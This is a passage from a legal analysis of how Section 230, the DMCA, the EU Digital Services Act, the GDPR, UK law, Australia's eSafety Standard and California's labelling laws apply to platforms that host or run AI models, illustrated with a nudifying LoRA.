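where *v* is the file's value to the host, *p* is the probability that the file makes the host liable and *L* is the cost if it does. Suppose a free download is worth $5 to the platform over its lifetime and a lawsuit costs $50,000. The host should then delete any file with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a lawsuit, even though up to 9,999 of every 10,000 such files would never have caused one. The file may be worth far more than $5 to the people who use it, but the host doesn't receive that value.

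A host worried about liability would probably start by removing files that look alarming, including some that safety researchers need. These researchers study models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed, and they use abusive text to build classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues needed unfiltered models, which knew more about biological weapons, to test whether their filtered models were safer.

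Removing a file can also break other people's work. Cheng, writing mainly about the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that software projects depend on one another in a way that social media posts do not. If a platform wrongly takes down a popular component, every project that relies on it may stop working. Applications that load weights from a Hugging Face repository face the same risk. Drawing on Gorwa and Veale's work, Cheng notes that models also raise the usual concerns about content, such as hate speech, that ordinary code seldom raises.

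These arguments are strong against a rule that makes hosts liable for every harmful file, whether or not they knew about it. They are much weaker against a duty that begins when somebody reports a particular file, because the host then has only that file to examine. The point about broken projects is also weak when the file is a LoRA that undresses people, because few legitimate applications would need it.

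Supporters of a shield also worry that a platform with a good defence may go bankrupt if it takes three years to establish it. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a company refused protection under Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that both big and small services will now find it harder to end such cases early. Techdirt makes the same complaint in the title of *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Unlike Meta, a volunteer-run repository probably can't afford a long case.

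Platforms try to pass responsibility to uploaders by contract. Hugging Face's terms make users "solely responsible" for what they post (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, 2026). But the colleague in the photograph never agreed to those terms, so they cannot stop her from suing the platform. To block her suit, the platform needs a legal rule that protects it, and the available rules treat storing a file, running a demonstration and selling inference differently.

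### Who provides the information under Section 230

Section 230 protects a defendant from a claim if three things are true. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which includes nearly any website. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information. That information must come from "another information content provider".

The last element causes most of the difficulty in applying the statute to AI. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. One picture can therefore have several providers, and a platform that is one of them loses its protection for that picture.

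Courts decide whether a platform has helped to "develop" content by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the content illegal. The Ninth Circuit set out this test in 2008 in a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose among the same categories when describing whom they would live with. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory answers, but that it kept its protection for a comments box where users could write whatever they liked.

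A repository that stores the stranger's LoRA looks like the comments box. The stranger made the file and wrote its description, while Hugging Face supplied the same storage, search and download count that it supplies for every model. If the colleague argued that Hugging Face should have removed the LoRA, she would be treating the company as a publisher, because deciding what to remove is part of publishing. She would probably lose under a leading 1997 ruling in favour of the internet company AOL, even if she had reported the file and Hugging Face had ignored her.

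The closest precedent is *Diep v. Apple*, in which customers lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app they had downloaded from Apple's App Store. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their main claims over Apple's decision to offer the app. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but it suggests that functional software can count as someone else's "information".

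Minnesota has given claimants an argument against shielding these platforms. Its ban on nudification tools, in force since 1 August 2026, covers tools offered for "access, download, or use", which may include a LoRA in a repository. xAI sued to block the law as a restriction on speech. In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state replies that it is regulating a technical tool, not content. A claimant could likewise argue that weights are a tool rather than "information", so Section 230 does not apply to them.

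That seems too quick. The state took its language about tools from *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 case that a website won under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit used that language to explain why the website's features did not make it a co-author of its users' posts. A court could also hold both that the state may regulate LoRAs as tools and that a stored LoRA is still information from another person. The judge in the Minnesota case has not settled any of this. In September he refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, and he left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

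Claimants can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, an example given by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, parents whose sons had died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed in 2021 because it did not depend on anything users had published. A similar claim against a repository would have to be based on something dangerous about the site itself, rather than the files on it.

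### Bouck v. Meta

A platform that runs a model does more than pass on a file. The most detailed American ruling on how Section 230 applies in that situation comes from an advertising case.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock that later became nearly worthless. Swindlers had promoted it with Facebook and Instagram ads that led to WhatsApp groups, where they persuaded people to buy. Some of the ads impersonated Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and the plaintiffs counted at least 86 versions featuring her in their complaint.

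The plaintiffs argued that Meta had helped make the ads through three of its tools. "Flexible Format" chose the pictures and layout, "Dynamic Creative" mixed an advertiser's materials into new combinations, and "Advantage+ Creative" used generative AI to write text and alter images. Meta answered that the tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the false content.

On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making "10% weekly returns". The tool produced that ad and others with new promises, including "steady weekly income with our proven system". The judge accepted that the tool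 would not have written these lines without a prompt, but still considered them Meta's creation.

The judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as licensed investment advisers, brokers and other professionals whose likenesses swindlers had used in ads. They argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* explains that the judge considered the targeting tools neutral and held that amplifying an ad only facilitated the fraud. Promoting other people's material remained protected, but generating new material might not be.

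Like *Garcia*, *Bouck* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and no other court has to follow it. The striking new sentences came from the journalist's test, so the plaintiffs would still have had to prove that Meta's AI wrote something false in the ads they saw.

They never got the chance, because on 11 June the judge dismissed the case under a 1998 federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over securities fraud. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the dismissal followed from the argument the plaintiffs had won with in March. If Meta had helped to write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to people buying shares, which the federal statute covers. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. This obstacle applies only to securities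 cases, so the colleague in the photograph would not face it.

A related case against Meta has gone further. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness, and in 2024 a different judge let his claims proceed despite Section 230. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec now Meta faces the fallout* reports that the case has reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

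### Criticism of the ruling

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the judge's reasoning unprecedented. They argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user is honest. They also think the judge could have stopped at finding that Meta might have contributed materially to the ads. By describing the new text as Meta's own creation, he made it easier to sue Meta as the direct wrongdoer. For some claims, such as false advertising, a direct wrongdoer can be liable without knowing that anything was false.

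A second criticism, more important to hosts, concerns the judge's holding that a jury could infer that Meta knew of the fraud because the ads had passed through its review system and were "facially ridiculous". Meta's reply that software had done the reviewing did not persuade him. In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on her blog, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that this reasoning penalises Meta for using automated review when it could have had no review at all. A post on Goldman's blog argues that the judge's treatment is superficial because he never seriously considered when a machine can be said to know something.

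If other courts agreed with the judge, a platform that scanned every uploaded LoRA would risk "knowing" about every file it processed, while a platform that scanned nothing could plead ignorance. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to avoid that result. As Cheng recounts, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy liable as a publisher because it removed some of its users' posts. The criticism is persuasive when a scanner finds nothing wrong with a file, but much less so when the scanner flags the file and the platform keeps it up.

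### Demonstrations and inference after Bouck

Suppose the photo editor is a Space running on Hugging Face's GPUs. Under *Bouck*, the nude picture is new material, and someone other than the visitor helped to create it. The visitor supplied a photograph of a clothed woman, and the model generated the part that makes the result illegal. That looks like a material contribution, but it is less clear whose contribution it was.

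Meta built Advantage+ Creative, decided what it would do and offered it to advertisers. A Space's developer makes those choices, and Hugging Face supplies the hardware. Cloud companies routinely run their customers' programs, and courts do not generally treat them as having created the output. Hugging Face therefore has a respectable argument that *Bouck* applies to the developer and not to the platform. The argument would be weaker if Hugging Face's staff had selected the Space for promotion and seen what it did.

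Selling inference is closer to Meta's position. The company whose computers run the model usually decides which models to offer, sets a price and returns the output to the customer. If Hugging Face only forwards the request to another company, it can say it carried the picture without creating it. That would be harder to say of models it runs on its own inference service.

Lawyers disagree about how far Section 230 covers AI-generated material. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI extracts quotations or snippets from other people's work, but that Section 230 was not built to protect what platforms generate themselves. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that the protection extends to generative AI platforms. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation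 algorithm as passive. But *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism and did not interpret Section 230. And the algorithm recommended posts that users had written, whereas an image model creates a new image.

Recent rulings have gone against companies that run their own models. In July 2026, Google failed to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, suggests that the Tennessee teenagers' suit over Grok could clarify the law on Section 230. A judge has refused to pause a separate class action by women or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. But Google and xAI, which makes Grok, built the models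 they run, so even a clear defeat for either would leave room to shield platforms that run models made by strangers.

### What a copyright notice against weights would have to show

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property. American law has a separate safe harbour for copyright in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512(c) protects a service from paying damages for infringing material that it stores at a user's direction. To qualify, the service must have an agent to receive complaints and a policy of expelling repeat infringers. It must not know about the infringement, or must act quickly once it does, and must not profit directly from infringement it has the power to control. It does not have to search for infringing files. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) records that Hugging Face has an address for takedown notices.

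A valid notice must identify the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material in enough detail for the host to find both. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are entitled to act for the copyright owner. These requirements are simple to meet for a pirated film, because the file is plainly a copy of the film.

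The sender of a notice about model weights needs to claim that the weights themselves contain a copy of the picture or are an unlawful adaptation of it. Showing that somebody trained the model on the picture is not enough, because the notice concerns the file that the host now stores. The trainer did any illegal copying involved in training, perhaps years ago on other computers.

The best evidence that a model has memorised a work would be a short prompt that makes it reproduce the work almost exactly. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that weights may count as copies if the model has memorised protected expression. European courts have disagreed. The English judge in the *Getty* case held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not a copy of anything, but a week later a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. A LoRA trained on twenty pictures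 by one illustrator is more likely to have memorised them than a base model trained on billions. If the LoRA has only learned her style, she has no claim, because copyright does not protect style.

The host does not need to resolve any of this, because it keeps its safe harbour by removing the file. A weak notice can therefore work as well as a strong one. An uploader can object, and if the complainant doesn't sue, the host should restore the file within 14 business days. But to object, the uploader must give their real name and address and accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court. Few pseudonymous hobbyists would do that to restore a watercolour LoRA. This procedure is better evidence for concerns about over-removal than most predictions about new laws.

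Section 512 would do little for the colleague in the photograph, since copyright does not protect a face. If she took the original photograph herself, she could send a notice about copies of the edited picture. A notice against the LoRA would fail unless its maker had trained it on her photographs and it reproduced them.

The safe harbour also fits storage much better than generation. Courts have let video sites keep its protection when their software automatically converts uploads into other formats, because conversion helps people see what a user stored. When a Space or an inference company generates an infringing picture, no user has uploaded it. The platform could still claim protection for storing the model, but probably not for generating the picture.

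### Conduits, caches and hosts in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has liability exemptions for three kinds of service, but courts and authorities can still order an exempt service to stop or prevent an infringement.

A "mere conduit" transmits information that a user provides, or gives access to a network. It keeps its exemption even if it knows what it is carrying, as long as it does not start the transmission, select who receives it or change the information. "Caching" means storing information automatically and temporarily to make onward transmission more efficient, as companies do when they keep short-lived copies of popular websites close to users. "Hosting" means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request.

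A model repository is a host rather than a caching service because its copies are permanent. A network that temporarily holds popular weights to speed up downloads might count as caching. A host is exempt from liability as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and quickly removes any it learns about. To be exempt from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

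Anyone can make a host aware of illegal content by sending a notice, but only if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. Few hosts could claim to be in doubt if a notice linked to a LoRA titled as a tool for undressing women, with sample pictures showing a named person naked. A notice that Stable Diffusion can produce nudes would not be enough, because any capable image model can do so and most of the nudes are legal.

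The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty on services to monitor what they store. Courts can still order a service to block particular material, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed orders that also cover equivalent posts. A host can easily block an identical copy of a LoRA. But if somebody trains it for another minute, nearly every number in its file changes while the pictures it produces look much the same, so it is hard to say what counts as equivalent.

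The DSA defines "illegal content" broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity", including the provision of services. Model weights might therefore qualify if a country bans possessing or supplying them, or if someone offers them as part of an illegal service. A Space that exists to make nudes of real people may well qualify now that the AI Act bans such systems. The ban may not apply to the platform directly, but the platform could lose its DSA exemption if it leaves the Space online after a clear notice. A general-purpose model that some people misuse would not usually be illegal in itself.

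The exemptions become doubtful when the platform generates something. Hugging Face hosts a Space's code and weights, but no user provided the nude picture before the Space produced it. Hugging Face's inference router might not qualify as a conduit for requests and replies, because a conduit must not select the recipient and the router by default chooses which company receives each request. Hugging Face could answer that it only chooses a route, as every network does. Even if that is right, the company that runs the model creates the reply and can hardly claim to be a conduit for it.

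After Google's AI summaries included false claims about two publishers, the Regional Court of Munich in Germany temporarily barred the company from repeating them. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they included connections found in none of the linked sources. As in the American rulings, the defendant had built the system itself.

### Russmedia and personal data

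The biggest recent threat to European hosts comes from data protection law. In 2018, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Russmedia had met its obligations under the ordinary hosting rules.

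The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled against Russmedia on 2 December 2025. It held that the company was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, together with the anonymous advertiser. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and has the main duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, change and pass on users' advertisements for its own purposes.

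As a controller, the site had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, before it published them. It had to refuse any such advertisement unless it had checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It also had to take security measures against copying by other sites. The Court held that a host cannot use the hosting exemption to escape these duties, and that the duties do not amount to general monitoring. One of the Court's advisers had recommended the opposite result on most of these points.

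The judgment concerns the rules that preceded the DSA, but the DSA also leaves the GDPR intact, so the reasoning probably carries over and could apply to some models. In 2024, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate her voice, which they considered to contain personal data. A LoRA that reproduces a particular woman's face and body would seem to contain personal data too, and if its maker trained it on sexual pictures of her, the data would be sensitive. A platform might then have to find out who uploaded the LoRA and whether the woman had agreed before anybody could download it.

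A court could distinguish Russmedia's site from a repository. People could read the advertisement, but they have to run a model to see what it produces, and a repository's terms may reserve fewer rights than Russmedia's did. The judgment also does not require hosts to inspect every upload equally closely. A platform could ask for proof of consent only when an upload's name or description refers to a real person, which would not affect most models. But supporters of a shield are right that checking uploads in advance is a bigger burden than removing them on notice, especially for small sites. In June 2026, Mike Masnick of Techdirt complained that the EU wants homegrown technology companies while its courts make them impossible.

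### The UK offence on CSAM generators

In 2025, the UK government proposed in its Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSAM image generator. A generator can be a program or information in electronic form, so the offence applies directly to model files. It covers a LoRA made or adapted for creating CSAM, but not a general-purpose image model merely because it could be misused.

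The bill kept the exceptions for conduits, caches and hosts that the UK had inherited from EU law. British lawmakers had done the same in 2015, when they made it a crime to possess a manual on abusing children. A repository that unknowingly stores a CSAM LoRA has a defence under the hosting exception, but it must remove the file promptly once it learns what it is. The exception protects storage, so it is a poor fit for a platform that knowingly runs such a generator.

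This seems a sensible compromise. The offence depends on what the file is for, so it does not cover general-purpose models, and the host does not have to guess.

No reported ruling appears to apply any of these rules to a platform that hosts other people's weights. In the table, "court, similar case" means a court has decided a comparable dispute about something else, and "inference" means the answer comes from the wording of the law or from more distant cases.

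| Doctrine | Storing weights | Running a demonstration | Selling inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Probably protected (court, similar case: *Diep*, on apps) | Uncertain; the Space's developer looks more like Meta than the platform does (inference from *Bouck*) | Doubtful for whoever runs the model, better for a router (inference from *Bouck*) |
| DMCA section 512 (US) | Protected if the host acts on valid notices (inference; courts have decided this for videos and other uploads) | Protected for the stored model, probably not for its output (inference) | Probably not protected for output (inference) |
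| DSA exemptions (EU) | Protected until the host knows of illegal content (inference) | Protected for stored files, doubtful for output (inference; a German court held Google responsible for its own AI's text) | Doubtful for whoever runs the model; a router may claim to be a conduit (inference) |
| GDPR after *Russmedia* (EU) | Possible duty to check before publishing a LoRA of a real person (inference; the Court decided this for classified advertisements) | The same possible duty (inference) | Depends on whether the platform or its customer decides how to use the data (inference) |
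| CSAM generator offence (UK) | Excepted until the host knows what the file is (inference from the bill) | Excepted for unknowing storage, probably not for knowingly running it (inference) | Probably not excepted if the company knows (inference) |

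## The case for giving hosting platforms safety duties of their own

A platform that hosts models can keep most of its legal protection even if it does nothing until somebody complains. Supporters of safety duties argue that the law should also require platforms to take precautions in advance, because a platform is often the only party a regulator can easily find.

People who make model variants for depicting identifiable individuals can use pseudonyms and live anywhere, but most of their files are on one website, Civitai, which has a known owner. If a regulator gets the site to change its rules, the change affects every uploader, including those no court could identify. The site can also remove a file within minutes of learning about it, while a lawsuit against the file's maker may take years.

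eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, calls hosting platforms "gatekeepers" and compares them to app stores. The idea is older than AI. In 1986, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman described a gatekeeper as someone who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it, as an accountant does by declining to approve false accounts. He thought the law should enlist gatekeepers only when penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers themselves and the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act. They must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoers must not be able to go elsewhere.

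Penalties clearly do little to deter pseudonymous uploaders. Platforms have some reason to remove abusive files, since they want to keep their business customers, but eSafety reports finding "nudify" models on Hugging Face. It is less clear that platforms can detect such files cheaply, or that uploaders could not post them elsewhere.

The comparison with app stores is also imperfect. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, and most iPhone owners get their apps from one store. But anyone can download a model from another website or copy it from a friend. Still, the face-swap audit offers some evidence that a gatekeeper's rules matter. Android apps did better in it than iPhone apps, possibly because of Google's rule on AI-generated content.

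### Australia's rules for model distribution platforms

Australia explicitly regulates hosts of AI models. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024. It applies to services based anywhere in the world, to the extent that they serve people in Australia.

The Standard mainly covers what Australian law calls class 1A material: child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material and extreme depictions of crime and violence. An ordinary nude picture of an adult is not class 1A material, so the Standard would not help the colleague in the photograph. Australia has a separate complaints scheme for intimate images, but it concerns the pictures themselves. If a visitor used the same LoRA on a photograph of a 15-year-old, the Standard would apply to the platform that hosted the LoRA.

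A service is a "model distribution platform" if it meets both parts of a definition:

- making machine-learning models available is among its purposes;
- it allows users to upload models.

Hugging Face and Civitai are clearly hosting platforms, but a developer that publishes only its own weights on its own website is not, because nobody else can upload there.

Section 13 of the Standard requires a platform's terms of use to forbid using the service for class 1A material or for class 1B material, which covers drugs and less extreme crime and violence. The terms must also require account holders to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" of somebody using any model they upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If somebody does, the terms must allow the platform to restrict or delete the model and to suspend users. A platform that learns that an uploader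 has broken the rule on uploads must enforce it appropriately, and must produce evidence that it did so if the case goes to court.

Section 15 applies once the platform learns of misuse, even if no one broke the platform's terms. Suppose the LoRA's page includes a sample picture that sexualises a child. The platform must remove the picture as soon as practicable and close the account of a user who repeatedly posts such material. It must also ensure that the user doesn't open another account, which is hard on a site that accepts pseudonyms. Checking everyone's identity would help, but innocent hobbyists would then have to hand over their documents too.

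The platform has a duty even if the illegal picture was never on its site. If it learns that someone in Australia has used a hosted model to make such material on a home computer, it must take "appropriate action", which can include limiting access to the model. This is the most important part of the Standard for open weights, because it requires the host to respond to misuse that happens after a model is downloaded.

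A platform may first hear about misuse from a complaint. It must give users in Australia an easy way to report illegal material, including anything its models have generated. Under section 28, it must promptly acknowledge each report, investigate it and tell the person who made it the outcome, unless the report is frivolous or eSafety is already dealing with the matter. Investigators must have suitable training. There is no fixed deadline comparable to the 48 hours in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act.

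Section 22 goes further than notice and removal: even before it learns of misuse, a platform must have systems that "effectively deter" and disrupt attempts to use the service for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The Standard's examples include software that looks for suspicious keywords, and hashing, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Hashing can catch a known picture on a LoRA's page but cannot show what a new LoRA can generate. Keyword searches can find a LoRA if its maker has described it honestly.

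A company that breaks the Standard can face a fine, a court order or a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### Lighter duties than for services that generate pictures

The Standard imposes more duties on a "high impact generative AI" service, which lets people generate material and can produce the most restricted kinds, including hard-core pornography and material that is illegal to distribute in Australia. A service is exempt if its controls make this risk immaterial. The photo editor's website would probably count as high impact if visitors could get sexually explicit pictures from it.

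| Duty | Model distribution platform | High impact generative AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Act on learning of child sexual exploitation material | Yes, including action on the model | Yes |
| Investigate complaints | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent the AI from generating such material | No | Yes |
| Test models regularly and fix the problems found | No | Yes |
| Make AI outputs distinguishable from other material | No | Yes |
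| Detect known CSAM | Only as part of general deterrence | Yes, where feasible and practicable |
| Have enough trained safety staff | Only trained investigators for complaints | Yes |

This division seems sensible for a platform that only stores files, since it can't filter pictures that people make on their own computers. But the lighter duties also apply to a platform that runs the models. Under a note in the eSafety Standard, a model distribution platform does not become a high impact service just because visitors can use a hosted model to generate such material. If the photo editor is a Space on Hugging Face's hardware, Hugging Face keeps the lighter duties, although it could stop the Space at any time. The Space's developer may be providing a high impact service, but that person could be as hard to find as the stranger who made the LoRA. The gatekeeper argument would support giving the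 platform more duties here.

An earlier draft would have given platforms more duties. According to its *Fact sheet* (2024), eSafety consulted companies and civil society groups and heard that some of the duties were disproportionate and infeasible. It then dropped five sections for model distribution platforms, including those on safety staff, investment in safety technology and assessing which design features could reduce risk. It also added proportionality to the factors that determine what is "appropriate".

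The draft would have let the regulator ask platforms how many of their models could foreseeably be used to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Platforms objected that they could not work this out. The objection was fair, because an accurate count might include every capable image model. Platforms now have to report only how many models they have identified as breaking their terms on such material. This figure is easier to produce but can mislead, because a platform that never checks for such models will report zero.

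eSafety also reduced the duties of companies that supply pre-trained models to other businesses, while the industry develops and Australia considers broader regulation. A host of other people's models can therefore have more duties under the Standard than the company that trained them. The Standard still affects developers indirectly. If Black Forest Labs uploads weights to Hugging Face, it is an account holder there and has to meet the condition about appropriate steps.

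### The dispute with GitHub

In early 2025, eSafety suggested that GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, consider whether it was a model distribution platform. In May, eSafety wrote again to say it considered GitHub to be one. It later released the correspondence.

The regulator, eSafety, was concerned that GitHub's terms did not seem to require uploaders to take appropriate steps against misuse. It was also concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to create CSAM. GitHub might have removed the original model, but eSafety understood that "the same or substantially the same model" was still available there. eSafety asked GitHub what it did when it learned of such misuse and how it handled complaints.

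GitHub answered that it was not designed to distribute models. It blocked ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes (about 105 megabytes). A separate feature accepted larger files, with a maximum size of between 2 and 5 gibibytes, but few people used it and it had bandwidth limits. GitHub argued that users mostly shared code and documentation related to models, often with links to weights stored elsewhere.

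The size limits are an obstacle to hosting large models. At two bytes per parameter, the 12 billion parameters of *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* take up 24 gigabytes, so someone would have to split them into about 230 ordinary files, or between five and twelve files using the special feature. But the limits hardly matter for a LoRA of a couple of hundred megabytes, which would fit in two or three ordinary files. A site badly suited to hosting base models may therefore still be a convenient place to share LoRAs that make those models dangerous.

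On 5 June, eSafety rejected GitHub's arguments. It said distributing models only had to be "a" purpose of the service, not its main one, and pointed to GitHub Models, a feature that lets developers try and use a selection of AI models. eSafety considered it irrelevant whether people could download those models. It also said users could deal with file size limits by splitting a model into several files or using GitHub's special feature for large files. GitHub might be "ill-suited" to sharing models, but it met the definition because it allowed people to share them.

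The regulator, eSafety, then argued more broadly that "models" in the Standard include supporting code and documentation, and even code for using a model hosted elsewhere. It relied on the Standard's explanatory statement, which mentions services that focus on sharing code but also make models available. That passage supports including a site such as GitHub, but it doesn't clearly show that a page of instructions counts as a model. If eSafety is right, almost any website where people share code could be a model distribution platform.

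GitHub still disagreed. In its last released email, it argued that it fell under the separate Australian code for social media services, because developers follow one another and discuss their work. This could matter a good deal, because the Standard does not apply to a service if another code more closely matches its predominant purpose. GitHub also denied that GitHub Models could satisfy the definition. It said that users could not upload anything to that feature, that GitHub chose the models but did not host them, and that the models had content filters nobody could turn off. On GitHub's account, eSafety had taken one part of the definition from GitHub Models and the other from ordinary repositories.

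GitHub's last argument was that it could not see how people used a model after downloading it, so it could not detect misuse or enforce many of the required policies. The released emails include no reply from eSafety, but the Standard suggests one. A host has to act if it becomes aware of misuse, but it does not have to monitor what happens on other people's computers. A victim, a police officer or a regulator can make it aware, as eSafety's email about Stable Diffusion 1.5 arguably did.

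No public decision appears to have settled the dispute. On the wording alone, eSafety has the stronger case on uploading, because "allows" is easy to satisfy. The argument about purpose is closer. If GitHub Models doesn't count, eSafety would have to show that sharing models is one of the purposes of GitHub's repositories, not just something some users do with them.

### Hugging Face changes its terms

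Hugging Face clearly distributes models. Later in 2025, eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns. Australians had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including pictures of real children and of survivors of abuse.

The new terms, worded much like section 13, require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The change evidently applies to uploaders everywhere, so a regulator in one country has altered a global platform's contract with its users, and most legislatures could not have reached as many developers as quickly.

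eSafety says that Hugging Face must now enforce the terms whenever it becomes aware of a breach, whether from users' reports or its own safety work. If it doesn't take appropriate action, eSafety can seek penalties.

A new clause lets Hugging Face remove a careless uploader's model without showing that the model is illegal. It also helps the regulator, because the company can no longer treat safety as entirely the uploader's responsibility. It will not deter someone who makes a LoRA to generate child abuse material, since that person is already ignoring the criminal law. The clause's effect depends on how often the company looks for breaches and what it does about them.

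The same announcement described action against a British company that ran three popular nudify services, which together received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. After an official warning that September, the company blocked Australian users. eSafety presents the two cases as parts of one strategy that targets consumer tools, the models behind them and the platforms that host the models.

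### California's law on labelling AI content

California has taken a narrower approach. From 1 January 2027, platforms that offer generative AI for download must not knowingly offer systems that don't label their output.

The labels come from the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which requires the provider of a generative system to put a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the system's pictures, video and audio. The disclosure must give the provider, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be very difficult to remove. The Act does not cover text. At first, it applied only to providers whose systems had more than a million monthly users.

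A provider that runs its own website can add these disclosures itself. But someone else may run an open-weight model without them, so lawmakers looked for other parties to regulate. Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), which the governor signed in October 2025, added duties for social media companies, camera makers and hosting platforms. It also postponed the start of the original Act to August 2026.

The definition of a hosting platform is missing a word or two, but Mayer Brown (2025) read it as covering any website or app that lets a California resident download the source code or model weights of a generative AI system, whether or not anyone pays. On that reading, it covers Hugging Face's repositories and probably GitHub's, but not a Space that people can only use in the browser or a company that only sells inference.

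### What a platform has to know

The Act does not define "knowingly", but a court might borrow the definition in California's Penal Code, which requires knowing the relevant facts but not knowing that the conduct is illegal. Under that definition, Hugging Face would break the law if it kept offering a model that it knew added no disclosures, even if its staff had never heard of AB 853. If nobody had tested the model or complained about it, the company would probably not be breaking the law.

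A platform that refused to read a detailed complaint would be in a weaker position, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If an automated check flagged the model, the question would be whether the platform knew what its software had found. The same question arose in *Bouck*, where the judge accepted that Meta might know about ads that only its software had reviewed.

A more serious difficulty is that the staff of any large platform already know that people who download an image model's weights can usually leave out the metadata, because separate software adds it after the weights generate the picture. If this general knowledge is enough, a platform would knowingly offer a non-compliant system almost every time it hosted an image model, and AB 853 would come close to banning such models from download in California.

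Lawmakers probably did not intend that. A court could avoid the result by looking at the whole package the developer published. If Black Forest Labs supplied weights with working code that adds a disclosure, the system would comply, even though a user could remove the code. The Act also requires disclosures only to the extent technically feasible, which gives open developers another argument. But it is unclear how much a developer must do when users can change everything it supplies.

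The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and only public lawyers such as the state's attorney general can sue. The California law counts each day as a separate violation for providers, social media companies and camera makers, but does not extend that rule to hosting platforms. A provider that broke the law for 30 days could owe $150,000, while a platform that offered one noncompliant model for the same period might owe $5,000. It is unclear whether each download would count as a separate violation.

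### SB 1000 and the duties of licensors

California changed the Act again on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) removed the threshold of a million users. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

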